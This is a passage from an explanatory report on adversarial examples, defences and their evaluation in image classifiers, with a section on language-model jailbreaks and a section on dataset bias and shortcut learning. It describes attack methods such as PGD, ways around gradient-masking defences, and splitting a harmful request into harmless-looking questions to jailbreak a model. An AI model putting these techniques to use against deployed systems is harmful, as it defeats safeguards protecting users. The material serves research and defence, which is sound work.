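The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the task and the method. On a second artificial dataset, made of binary values, Schmidt and colleagues found that linear classifiers needed extra data, but not when each input was rounded to the nearer of its two possible values. Results also varied in the sphere experiments. Gilmer and colleagues tried a network whose non-linear step squares its input, which suits a task about distances from a centre. With an unlimited supply of examples, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With only a million, 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were wrong, and it had adversarial examples even though its estimated error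 rate was about one in 10²⁰. The more conventional network still had adversarial examples after training on 50 million examples.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which needs far less data. It relies on the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about √2 times its radius apart. That distance is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one, so linking points less than about 1.5 apart joins the inner points together and leaves the outer ones isolated. This gives a nearly perfect classifier, even under attack, from a modest number of examples. Whether a dataset is too small therefore depends on the learning method.

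### Patterns that people don't use

The usual loss doesn't measure whether a network relies on the same evidence as a person, so a network will use any faint patterns in the data that really predict the label. A small perturbation can reverse these patterns because they are faint. On this view, an adversarial example occurs when a network responds correctly to a pattern that an attacker has changed.

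Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that f(x) tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Non-robust features still predict the label in ordinary new images, unlike shortcuts, which are cues that stop working in the conditions of use.

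Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target class, and altered the photograph slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They replaced the correct label with the target. A picture that people would recognise as a dog might now carry the label "cat".
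4. They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they picked the targets at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine.

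| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more striking because a network that had learned from the visible content of those pictures would have given every ordinary dog the next label on the list and scored close to zero. The network instead scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in unaltered photographs.

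The journal Distill published several replies in 2019. Gabriel Goh showed that some of the accuracy in the random-target version could come from robust features, because the alterations also shift these slightly. This objection applies much less to the next-class version. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, and suggested that the new network was partly copying what the old one knew. Preetum Nakkiran designed perturbations that fooled the original network but taught a new network almost nothing useful. He also built a dataset with no non-robust features, and ordinary training on it still produced a vulnerable network. The relabelling experiment shows that many adversarial perturbations contain predictive patterns, but Nakkiran's examples show that not all of them do.

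### Features that share directions

At each layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers. Many researchers think of a feature, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in the space that these numbers define. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if their directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement researchers call superposition. This works well as long as few features are present at once.

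Overlapping features interfere with each other, because activating one slightly activates the others. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An attacker who raises the activation of each of those 100 by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5, to the first feature's activation. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features together, so training does little to reduce this interference.

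Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Conversely, making the networks more robust through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they found indirect signs that robust versions had less superposition, but they could not change superposition directly to see whether vulnerability changed too.

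Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. Their networks had to identify the class with the most evidence after passing all the evidence through a narrow layer. When the layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, the attacks closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks also depended on the overlaps, rising from 5% when the networks had arranged their features differently to 98% when the arrangements were nearly identical.

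The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow final layer on CIFAR-10, then compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the effect the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so something other than crowding in that layer was responsible for most of their structure. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that a formula for the attack does not by itself establish superposition as the cause.

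Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He built data with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, using the faint ones to represent non-robust features. With adversarial training, a small network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of rarity he tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 features at two of those levels. The experiment's design nearly guarantees that adversarial training removes the faint features. The strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, and a rough calculation from the published settings puts the permitted perturbation at about five times the largest value a faint feature could take, so a network could hardly have protected the faint features.

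### How the explanations fit together

Most of this evidence supports a combined explanation. A limited dataset contains faint patterns that predict the label, and training that rewards only accuracy leads a network to use them. The network may store these patterns in overlapping directions, and its nearly linear response lets an attacker combine many small changes to the input into a large change in the output. Geometric arguments describe how close the resulting errors are likely to be to correctly classified inputs.

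The explanations conflict when each is presented as the main cause. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, whereas Salvatore and colleagues regard the size of the class regions as fundamental. Researchers disagree more sharply about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that fragility depends on the pattern itself and the size of the permitted perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. If they are right, a network with more room to represent features should be safer. If the pattern itself is fragile, more room will not help, and the developer has to prevent the network from using some useful information.

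### Is the vulnerability unavoidable?

None of the five explanations proves that a network classifying real photographs must be vulnerable. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes results that depend on a classifier making some ordinary errors from results that apply even to one that makes none. The limit for the two spheres depends on ordinary errors, so it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, such as a simple program that measures a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15. That program stays right under any perturbation smaller than 0.15. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier, but only for classes much more spread out than photographs are. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes similar theorems about points spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, which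 have the same limitation.

People recognise the panda both before and after the alteration, so it is possible to classify both images correctly. If a theorem implied otherwise, one of its assumptions would have to be false for such images.

Comparing networks with people somewhat favours people, because researchers calculate perturbations against a network and choose ones that leave human judgement intact. Nobody has carried out a white-box attack on human vision, because nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a particular person's answer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and found that perturbations designed to fool several networks also shifted people's answers. Human vision therefore shows that a system can resist the perturbations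 that defeat current networks, but not that a system can resist every perturbation of the same size. It also does not give developers a method for building a resistant system.

There is better evidence that ordinary training contributes to the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network with enough units can represent a function that resists small perturbations, but that standard training does not require the network to learn one. Gilmer and colleagues gave their squaring network weights that already classified every point on the spheres correctly, then trained it in the usual way. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. Training had made a perfect classifier worse because the loss measures average performance, which very rare errors barely affect.

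Where a claimant has to show that a safer design was feasible, a proof that all classifiers are vulnerable would defeat the claim, whereas a weakness that comes from the choice of training method might support it. Current networks provide some evidence of what other training methods can achieve. Salvatore and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks under attacks that could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but 0% under attack, while one designed and trained for robustness classified 71.07% correctly under attack. No theorem establishes how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable.

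## Defences against adversarial examples and how they are tested

Nearly all networks that stay reasonably accurate under attack do so because of adversarial training, in which software attacks the network during training and adjusts its weights so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. Researchers report both clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated threat model. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look higher than it is, and many defences have lost most of their measured robust accuracy when someone tried a better attack.

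### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are, whereas adversarial training lowers it on the worst permitted version of each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of [ average over (x, y) of ( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ) ].

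As before, J is the loss and θ stands for the weights, while δ is the perturbation. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the software approximates it. For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the usual procedure for each training image is as follows:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the image.
2. Apply the fast gradient sign method, moving every value by 2/255.
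3. Cut back any total change larger than 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

The attack in steps 1 to 4 is projected gradient descent (PGD). It makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Developers can avoid most of that extra computation by using a one-step attack, but the training may then collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, at a limit of 16/255 had a clean accuracy of 74.61% and a robust accuracy of zero, so measuring only clean accuracy would not have revealed the collapse.

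Even successful adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The theory of non-robust features predicts this, since a network that stops using fragile but useful patterns has less information to work with. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Clean accuracy was lower in the robust models by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The loss may also be larger for some groups of people than for others.

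Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on how common attacks are. The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison had an average robust accuracy of 46.7%. If an ordinary network misclassifies every altered input, and all errors are equally serious, such a model makes fewer errors overall only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of the inputs. Few systems are attacked that often. The threshold is lower if a deliberate error is much worse than an accidental one, for example because the attacker can choose the moment when a car misses a stop sign.

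### The best results and the remaining gap

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. The table shows the leaderboard's most robust models, as Bunzel listed them in July 2026. The threat model is white-box and untargeted.

| Dataset | Largest change to any value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
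| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure allows the attacker only half as large a change as the CIFAR-10 figure, so the two are not directly comparable.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set all three records by adding a step to networks that had already gone through adversarial training. The step replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself, which blocks small variations that an attacker might exploit. It raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. But it also leaves an attack with no slope to follow for those values, which can make a network look more robust than it is, so the scores without the step are the safer figures.

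Progress since then has been slow. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, improved adversarial training by guiding it with the internal representations of an image generator. Their best networks reached 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet, under the same limits as the table.

More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network held the 73.71% record on CIFAR-10, trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images each and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. Their record network needed a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

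Part of the gap comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had misclassified, and the team concluded that 727 of them no longer clearly showed the labelled object. These images are not adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must keep its true label. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This estimate is rough because there were only three human raters, all from the same team, but it suggests that the limit of 8/255 is too high for some of these tiny pictures.

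Larger ordinary networks also seem to resist some changes to images better. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in training data. However, the attacks were masks, image corruptions and changes of style, which are much weaker than a white-box attack.

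### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger attack would fail. A certified defence provides such a proof for perturbations up to a stated size. Randomized smoothing is a certified defence that works with a network of any design. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019. The method makes many copies of the image, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the class that the network chooses most often.

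Suppose the network chooses class A for a share pA of the noisy copies, and no other class for more than a share pB. The answer then stays the same under every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula works because an attacker who moves the image by a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how fast the shares can change. In the worst case, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These become equal when d reaches R.

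If σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. This distance covers any change to a single number in the image, even from 0 to 1, but is far too small to cover a faint change to the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is more than ten times the certified distance. A perturbation of size 1.16 spread evenly over the image changes each number by less than 1/255.

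Adding more noise does not solve this. If the shares stayed at 0.99 and 0.01, a certified distance of 12.2 would need a σ of about 5.2, roughly five times the full range from black to white. No network could recognise anything under that much noise, so the shares would not stay at those values.

The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is correct. The software estimates the shares from a sample, often of about 1,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, and classifying one image takes about 1,000 times as much computation. Programs that check certificates can also have bugs, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a benchmark called SoundnessBench revealed some in three established programs.

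Attacks and certificates are still useful together because they give upper and lower limits on a model's true robust accuracy, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. If an attack defeats a model on 40% of test images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 60%. If the developer can certify correct answers for 30% of the images at the same perturbation size, robust accuracy is at least 30%. In practice the two limits are often far apart.

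### Why so many defences failed

PGD and similar attacks follow the slopes of the loss. A defence can stop them by making the slopes useless without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a filter might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the slope is zero and the attack has nothing to follow. But the rounded image is close to the original, so an attacker can calculate the slopes as if the filter were absent and then check whether the resulting image fools the full system. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the slopes over many random draws.

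In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such methods to defeat, wholly or in part, seven defences from a single conference. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. After 2018, most researchers who proposed a defence tried at least one such attack, but this did not help much. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences whose designers had attempted adaptive tests. Schwinn and colleagues note that the attacks needed to expose a flawed defence often already existed when its designers published it.

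A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers using a ranking rule. It scored well under AutoAttack. Its designers also ran an attack from a blank image towards "cat" and saw cat-like shapes appear, which was encouraging because the same happens with truly robust networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then tested it with progressively stronger attacks, keeping the perturbation limit at 8/255.

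| Attack on the CIFAR-10 version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD prepared on a copy that uses plain averages instead of the ranking rule | 32.6% |
| The same, with slopes averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest drop came from removing the ranking rule while preparing the attack, which shows that the rule had worked mostly by hiding the slopes. An earlier version of this evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations far above the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues then saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program.

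The same doubts apply to purification, in which an image generator adds noise to the input and reconstructs a clean picture for the classifier. *NADD* (2026), a purification defence, reports record robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, and it also did well on CIFAR-10 against an attack that approximates the slopes and averages over random draws. However, according to Talluri, earlier purification defences collapsed when attackers calculated the slopes correctly instead of approximating them. *DIGN* (2026), a noise-based defence, reports 76.11% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about 29 points more than an adversarially trained network of the same width. Past experience suggests treating such a large gain as provisional until adaptive attacks have failed to reduce it.

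### Standard tests and their limits

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 in response to weak testing of defences. It is a fixed combination of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. It needs no tuning, so researchers cannot choose settings that happen to suit their own defence. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 defended models, in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

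Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation procedure at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them. It also accepts results from outside adaptive attacks, partly to stop developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack. A RobustBench score is therefore fairly reliable for an adversarially trained network. If a vendor runs AutoAttack on a randomised defence, the score looks similar but is much weaker evidence of robustness.

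Some errors in testing are easy to detect. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit can replace the whole picture, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read ballots, one unlimited attack still left 16% accuracy, which showed that the attack was failing. Zhang and colleagues used another check, rebuilding a network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound test should find all of these, but the original test of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence found only 60%.

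Test results also depend on the software used to run the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved. Versions of the same attack from two software libraries scored 90.9% and 26%. A developer who used the weaker version could unintentionally make a defence look stronger than it is.

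### Protecting the whole system

A system can be safe even if one of its networks can be fooled. If a car's camera network misreads a stop sign, a map may show that the junction has one. A laser scanner cannot read signs, but it can detect a pedestrian whom a patch has hidden from the camera network. The tests on production cars, in which few published attacks worked, suggest that even a simple memory of recently seen signs can help.

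A second source of information, such as a map, helps less if it tends to fail when the first does. Suppose stickers make the camera network misread a stop sign on 80% of approaches, and the map omits 2% of stop signs. If these failures are independent, both happen on 1.6% of approaches. But if an attacker chooses a stop sign that the map omits, both sources fail on 80% of approaches to it. A second network that uses the same camera may add little protection, since adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others.

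The system also needs a rule for what to do when its sources disagree, such as slowing down, handing control to a person or stopping in a safe place. Disagreement is a better trigger than low confidence, because networks often classify adversarial examples with high confidence. But some disagreements will be false alarms, because maps go out of date and road crews put up temporary signs, and a sudden stop on a motorway is dangerous. An attacker might also be able to halt traffic with a few stickers. Developers therefore need to test the complete system against an attacker who knows about the map, the second sensor and the stopping rule.

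### Language models

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models faces the same difficulties, but worse. They first argue that the problem is harder to define. An image classifier has one task, and an attack on it either produces a wrong label or doesn't. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to block, and someone has to decide whether that content is harmful. The attacker may write anything, and in some studies may also retrain the model. Some successes are trivial, such as getting the model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied.

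Defences are harder to build for text because developers cannot easily search for the worst attack. Text changes in whole words or parts of words, so gradients are a poor guide to which changes will succeed, and people still find better attacks than automatic methods do. Adversarial training therefore covers mainly the attacks already found. Certified defences can guarantee little when nobody can define a limit on how the input may change.

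Evaluation has become less reliable too. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and this judge can be wrong or be attacked. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does may get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Testers also have to measure how helpful the model remains, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Companies may change their models without notice, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat.

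Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. One is that the field has moved from artificial problems to real ones, which were bound to be messier. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because some outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, are never acceptable. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A third view is that layers of filters and monitoring around the model may reduce the risk enough. They accept that such layers protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.

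The fourth view is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. In the prompt-injection contest with 464 participants, for example, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but if attempts were independent, a persistent attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 140 attempts. Lower average rates still have some practical value, because an attack that needs 140 attempts is easier to notice and block than one that works immediately.

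Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on narrower, formally defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They suggest testing for one type of harm at a time and using models that other researchers can download.

### What a claim of robustness must specify

A claim that an image classifier is robust has to state the threat model, including the distance measure and the limit on the attacker's changes. The CIFAR-10 network that Huang and colleagues trained has a robust accuracy of 91.74% if the attacker may change each value in the image by up to 2/255, but 72.03% if the limit is 8/255. If a vendor advertises a classifier as "92% robust" without giving the limit, a buyer cannot tell which limit the figure refers to. If the vendor tested altered physical objects, the claim should also give the camera distances and the lighting.

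The buyer needs the clean accuracy of both the product and a comparable ordinary network on the same data, to see how much accuracy was lost in making the product robust. The buyer also needs to know how many test images were used and where they came from. Zhang and colleagues measured the 11.3% on 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way. That was precise enough to refute a claim of 62%, but would not be enough to rank two similar products.

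A vendor that claims its model is robust should state the attacks used, the software and its version, the number of steps and, for a randomised defence, the number of random draws. It should also state who carried out adaptive attacks and whether they had full access to the defence. If the vendor relies on a certificate, it should give the certified distance and the share of test images for which the answer was both certified and correct.

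For a language-model agent, the vendor should also state in the threat model how many attempts the attacker had and who judged the results. Any claim should specify the version tested and whether the figures apply to the model alone or to the system around it, because an update to either can make them obsolete. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, which nobody can assess until the provider has stated the level in terms like these.

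## What dataset bias is and how networks learn it

Networks also fail without an attacker because of dataset bias, a systematic mismatch between a dataset and what it is meant to represent. If a hospital collects X-rays to train a classifier and loses a random tenth of them, the loss does not cause bias, because the remaining X-rays still represent its patients. If it instead leaves out every X-ray from the night shift, the rest may not represent its patients, because those who arrive at night are often more seriously ill. Collecting twice as many daytime X-rays would not fix the bias.

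Whether a dataset is biased depends on its purpose. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a collection of indoor furniture pictures, which would contain few social stereotypes but represent the wider world very badly. The same collection could be good training data for a furniture shop's search tool.

### Other meanings of "bias"

In statistics, an estimation method is biased if its average result over many samples differs from the true value. This can happen even with representative data. Suppose someone estimates the variance in people's heights by measuring ten randomly chosen people and averaging their squared differences from the group's own mean. This formula gives, on average, only 90% of the true variance. Dataset bias is also a common cause of statistical bias. For example, accuracy on images from one scanner is a biased estimate of accuracy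 in hospitals that use other scanners.

Engineers call the preferences built into a model's design its "inductive bias". For example, a convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Without some such preference, no network could generalise from its training examples.

A network's preference that looks built in may come from its training data. In a 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time, and people chose it 96% of the time. The researchers then trained the same design on a version of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by those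 of paintings, and it chose the shape 81% of the time.

An unequal outcome is a difference in results between groups, such as a higher error rate for women than for men. Dataset bias can cause one, but so can the task itself. Tumours are harder to see in dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, so a network trained on representative scans might still miss a larger share of their tumours. Dataset bias can also lower accuracy equally for everyone.

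Whether a system discriminates unlawfully is a legal question that depends on which groups the law protects and whether the system's user can justify the difference between groups. Because "bias" has so many meanings, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software, prefers the term "demographic differential" for an error rate that varies between groups. It explains this choice in a set of slides, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025).

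### How bias gets into a dataset

Under-representation means that a dataset contains too few examples of some group or situation. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined two benchmark collections of face photographs. By their classification, 79.6% of the people in one collection and 86.2% of those in the other had lighter skin. When a group makes up a small share of a test set, the overall error rate can also hide frequent errors on that group. If software misjudges 30% of darker-skinned faces and 1% of the rest, its overall error rate on the second collection is only about 5%.

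An accidental correlation links the label to something irrelevant. Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with a surgical pen, so pen marks are probably more common in photographs of melanoma. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a network that classifies moles. It correctly identified 84% of harmless moles as harmless when they had no pen marks, but only 46% of the same moles when they did.

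Faulty labels give the network wrong answers to learn from. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) labelled a large public collection of chest X-rays with software that read radiologists' written reports. If such software overlooks a phrase that one department uses for pneumonia, it will label that department's pneumonia patients as healthy, and a network trained on those labels will learn to do the same. Random labelling mistakes are usually less harmful because they do not teach the network a consistent error.

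A label is a poor proxy when it accurately records something other than what the model is meant to predict. The best-known example is commercial software, examined in a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that helped US hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted future health-care costs, which are easy to measure and usually rise with illness. However, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients received lower scores than equally ill white patients.

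At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Neither more data nor a more accurate prediction of costs would have solved the problem. A test set with the same labels would not have revealed it either, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

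### Telling datasets apart

If several large collections of photographs all represented the visual world well, nobody should be able to tell which collection a photograph came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* by training a simple classifier to name the source of a photograph, using 1,000 images from each of 12 collections. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. They then cut out the cars from five collections to remove differences in scenery, and the classifier still identified the source in 61% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, and another had many racing cars.

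These differences affected practical performance. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars and measured success with average precision, a score that rewards ranking the right pictures first. The average score was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. There were exceptions, such as a classifier trained to find people in ImageNet, which did better on average in the other collections, mainly because two of them were very easy.

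Torralba and Efros suggested several causes. The makers of each collection preferred certain kinds of scene, photographers tend to take similar pictures of the same object, and one labeller may write "grass" where another writes "lawn". A less obvious cause is the choice of counterexamples, such as the pictures without cars that a car detector also learns from. A collection can include only a tiny sample of these. When the researchers tested detectors on counterexamples pooled from six collections, performance fell by about 20% for three of the collections.

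Liu and He repeated the source-naming test with modern networks and much larger collections designed to be varied. With three collections, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six, its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the three-collection version, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

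Liu and He found that the network was doing more than memorising pictures or detecting traces of file compression. When they drew three samples at random from one collection and treated them as separate datasets, accuracy on new images fell to the level of guessing. When they shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most compression traces, accuracy was still 68.4%. They could not identify exactly which differences the network had used. Later in 2024, Boya Zeng, Yida Yin and Zhuang Liu replaced the pictures with simplified versions, such as outlines or written descriptions, and classifiers still did much better than chance. The collections therefore differ in what their pictures show as well as in technical quality.

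Other researchers have adapted the method. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists uses in emotion recognition, number-plate reading and a comparison of 15 public collections of brain scans. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a related test by Model and Shamir, who cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each picture in several object-recognition collections. A classifier that can identify the object from this piece must be using something other than the object.

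If a model can accurately identify which collection an image came from, the collections differ, but this does not show which is less representative or whether the difference matters. Holiday photographs and product pictures are easy to tell apart, and each collection may suit its purpose. The difference becomes dangerous when the source also predicts the label, as it did in several medical datasets.

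### Why training rewards shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not when the network is used. Training lowers the average loss, and using a cue that works for most training images lowers it even if the cue is unrelated to the task.

Suppose a developer wants to tell cows from camels and has 500 pictures of each. In 950 of the 1,000 pictures, the animal is in its usual surroundings, with cows on grass and camels on sand. In the other 50, the surroundings are reversed. A rule that uses only the background gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong, so it scores 95%. On new pictures in which each animal appears equally often on grass and sand, it scores 50%, no better than guessing. A test set split off from the original collection would have about the same mix as the full set, so the rule would score about 95% there too, and the developer would see no sign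 of a problem.

Now suppose that the network could instead learn a rule based on the animal's shape, which is right for 90% of pictures whatever the background. This rule is safer in unfamiliar surroundings, but it has a higher loss on the training data. If the network answers with a confidence of 0.95, the background rule has an average loss of

−0.95 × ln 0.95 − 0.05 × ln 0.05 = 0.20.

The same calculation for the shape rule, with a confidence of 0.90, gives 0.33. Guessing with a confidence of 0.50 gives 0.69. Training that compares only these averages will select the background rule.

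A network can use both cues, and if the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background, the best combination lowers the loss to 0.12 but gives the same answers as the background alone. The odds are 19 to 1 for the answer the background suggests and 9 to 1 for the answer the shape suggests, so when the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 for the background's answer. The network therefore still misclassifies all 50 reversed pictures, though with less confidence. The shape would outweigh the background if it were right more than 95% of the time, so a shortcut is most harmful when the proper evidence is hard to read.

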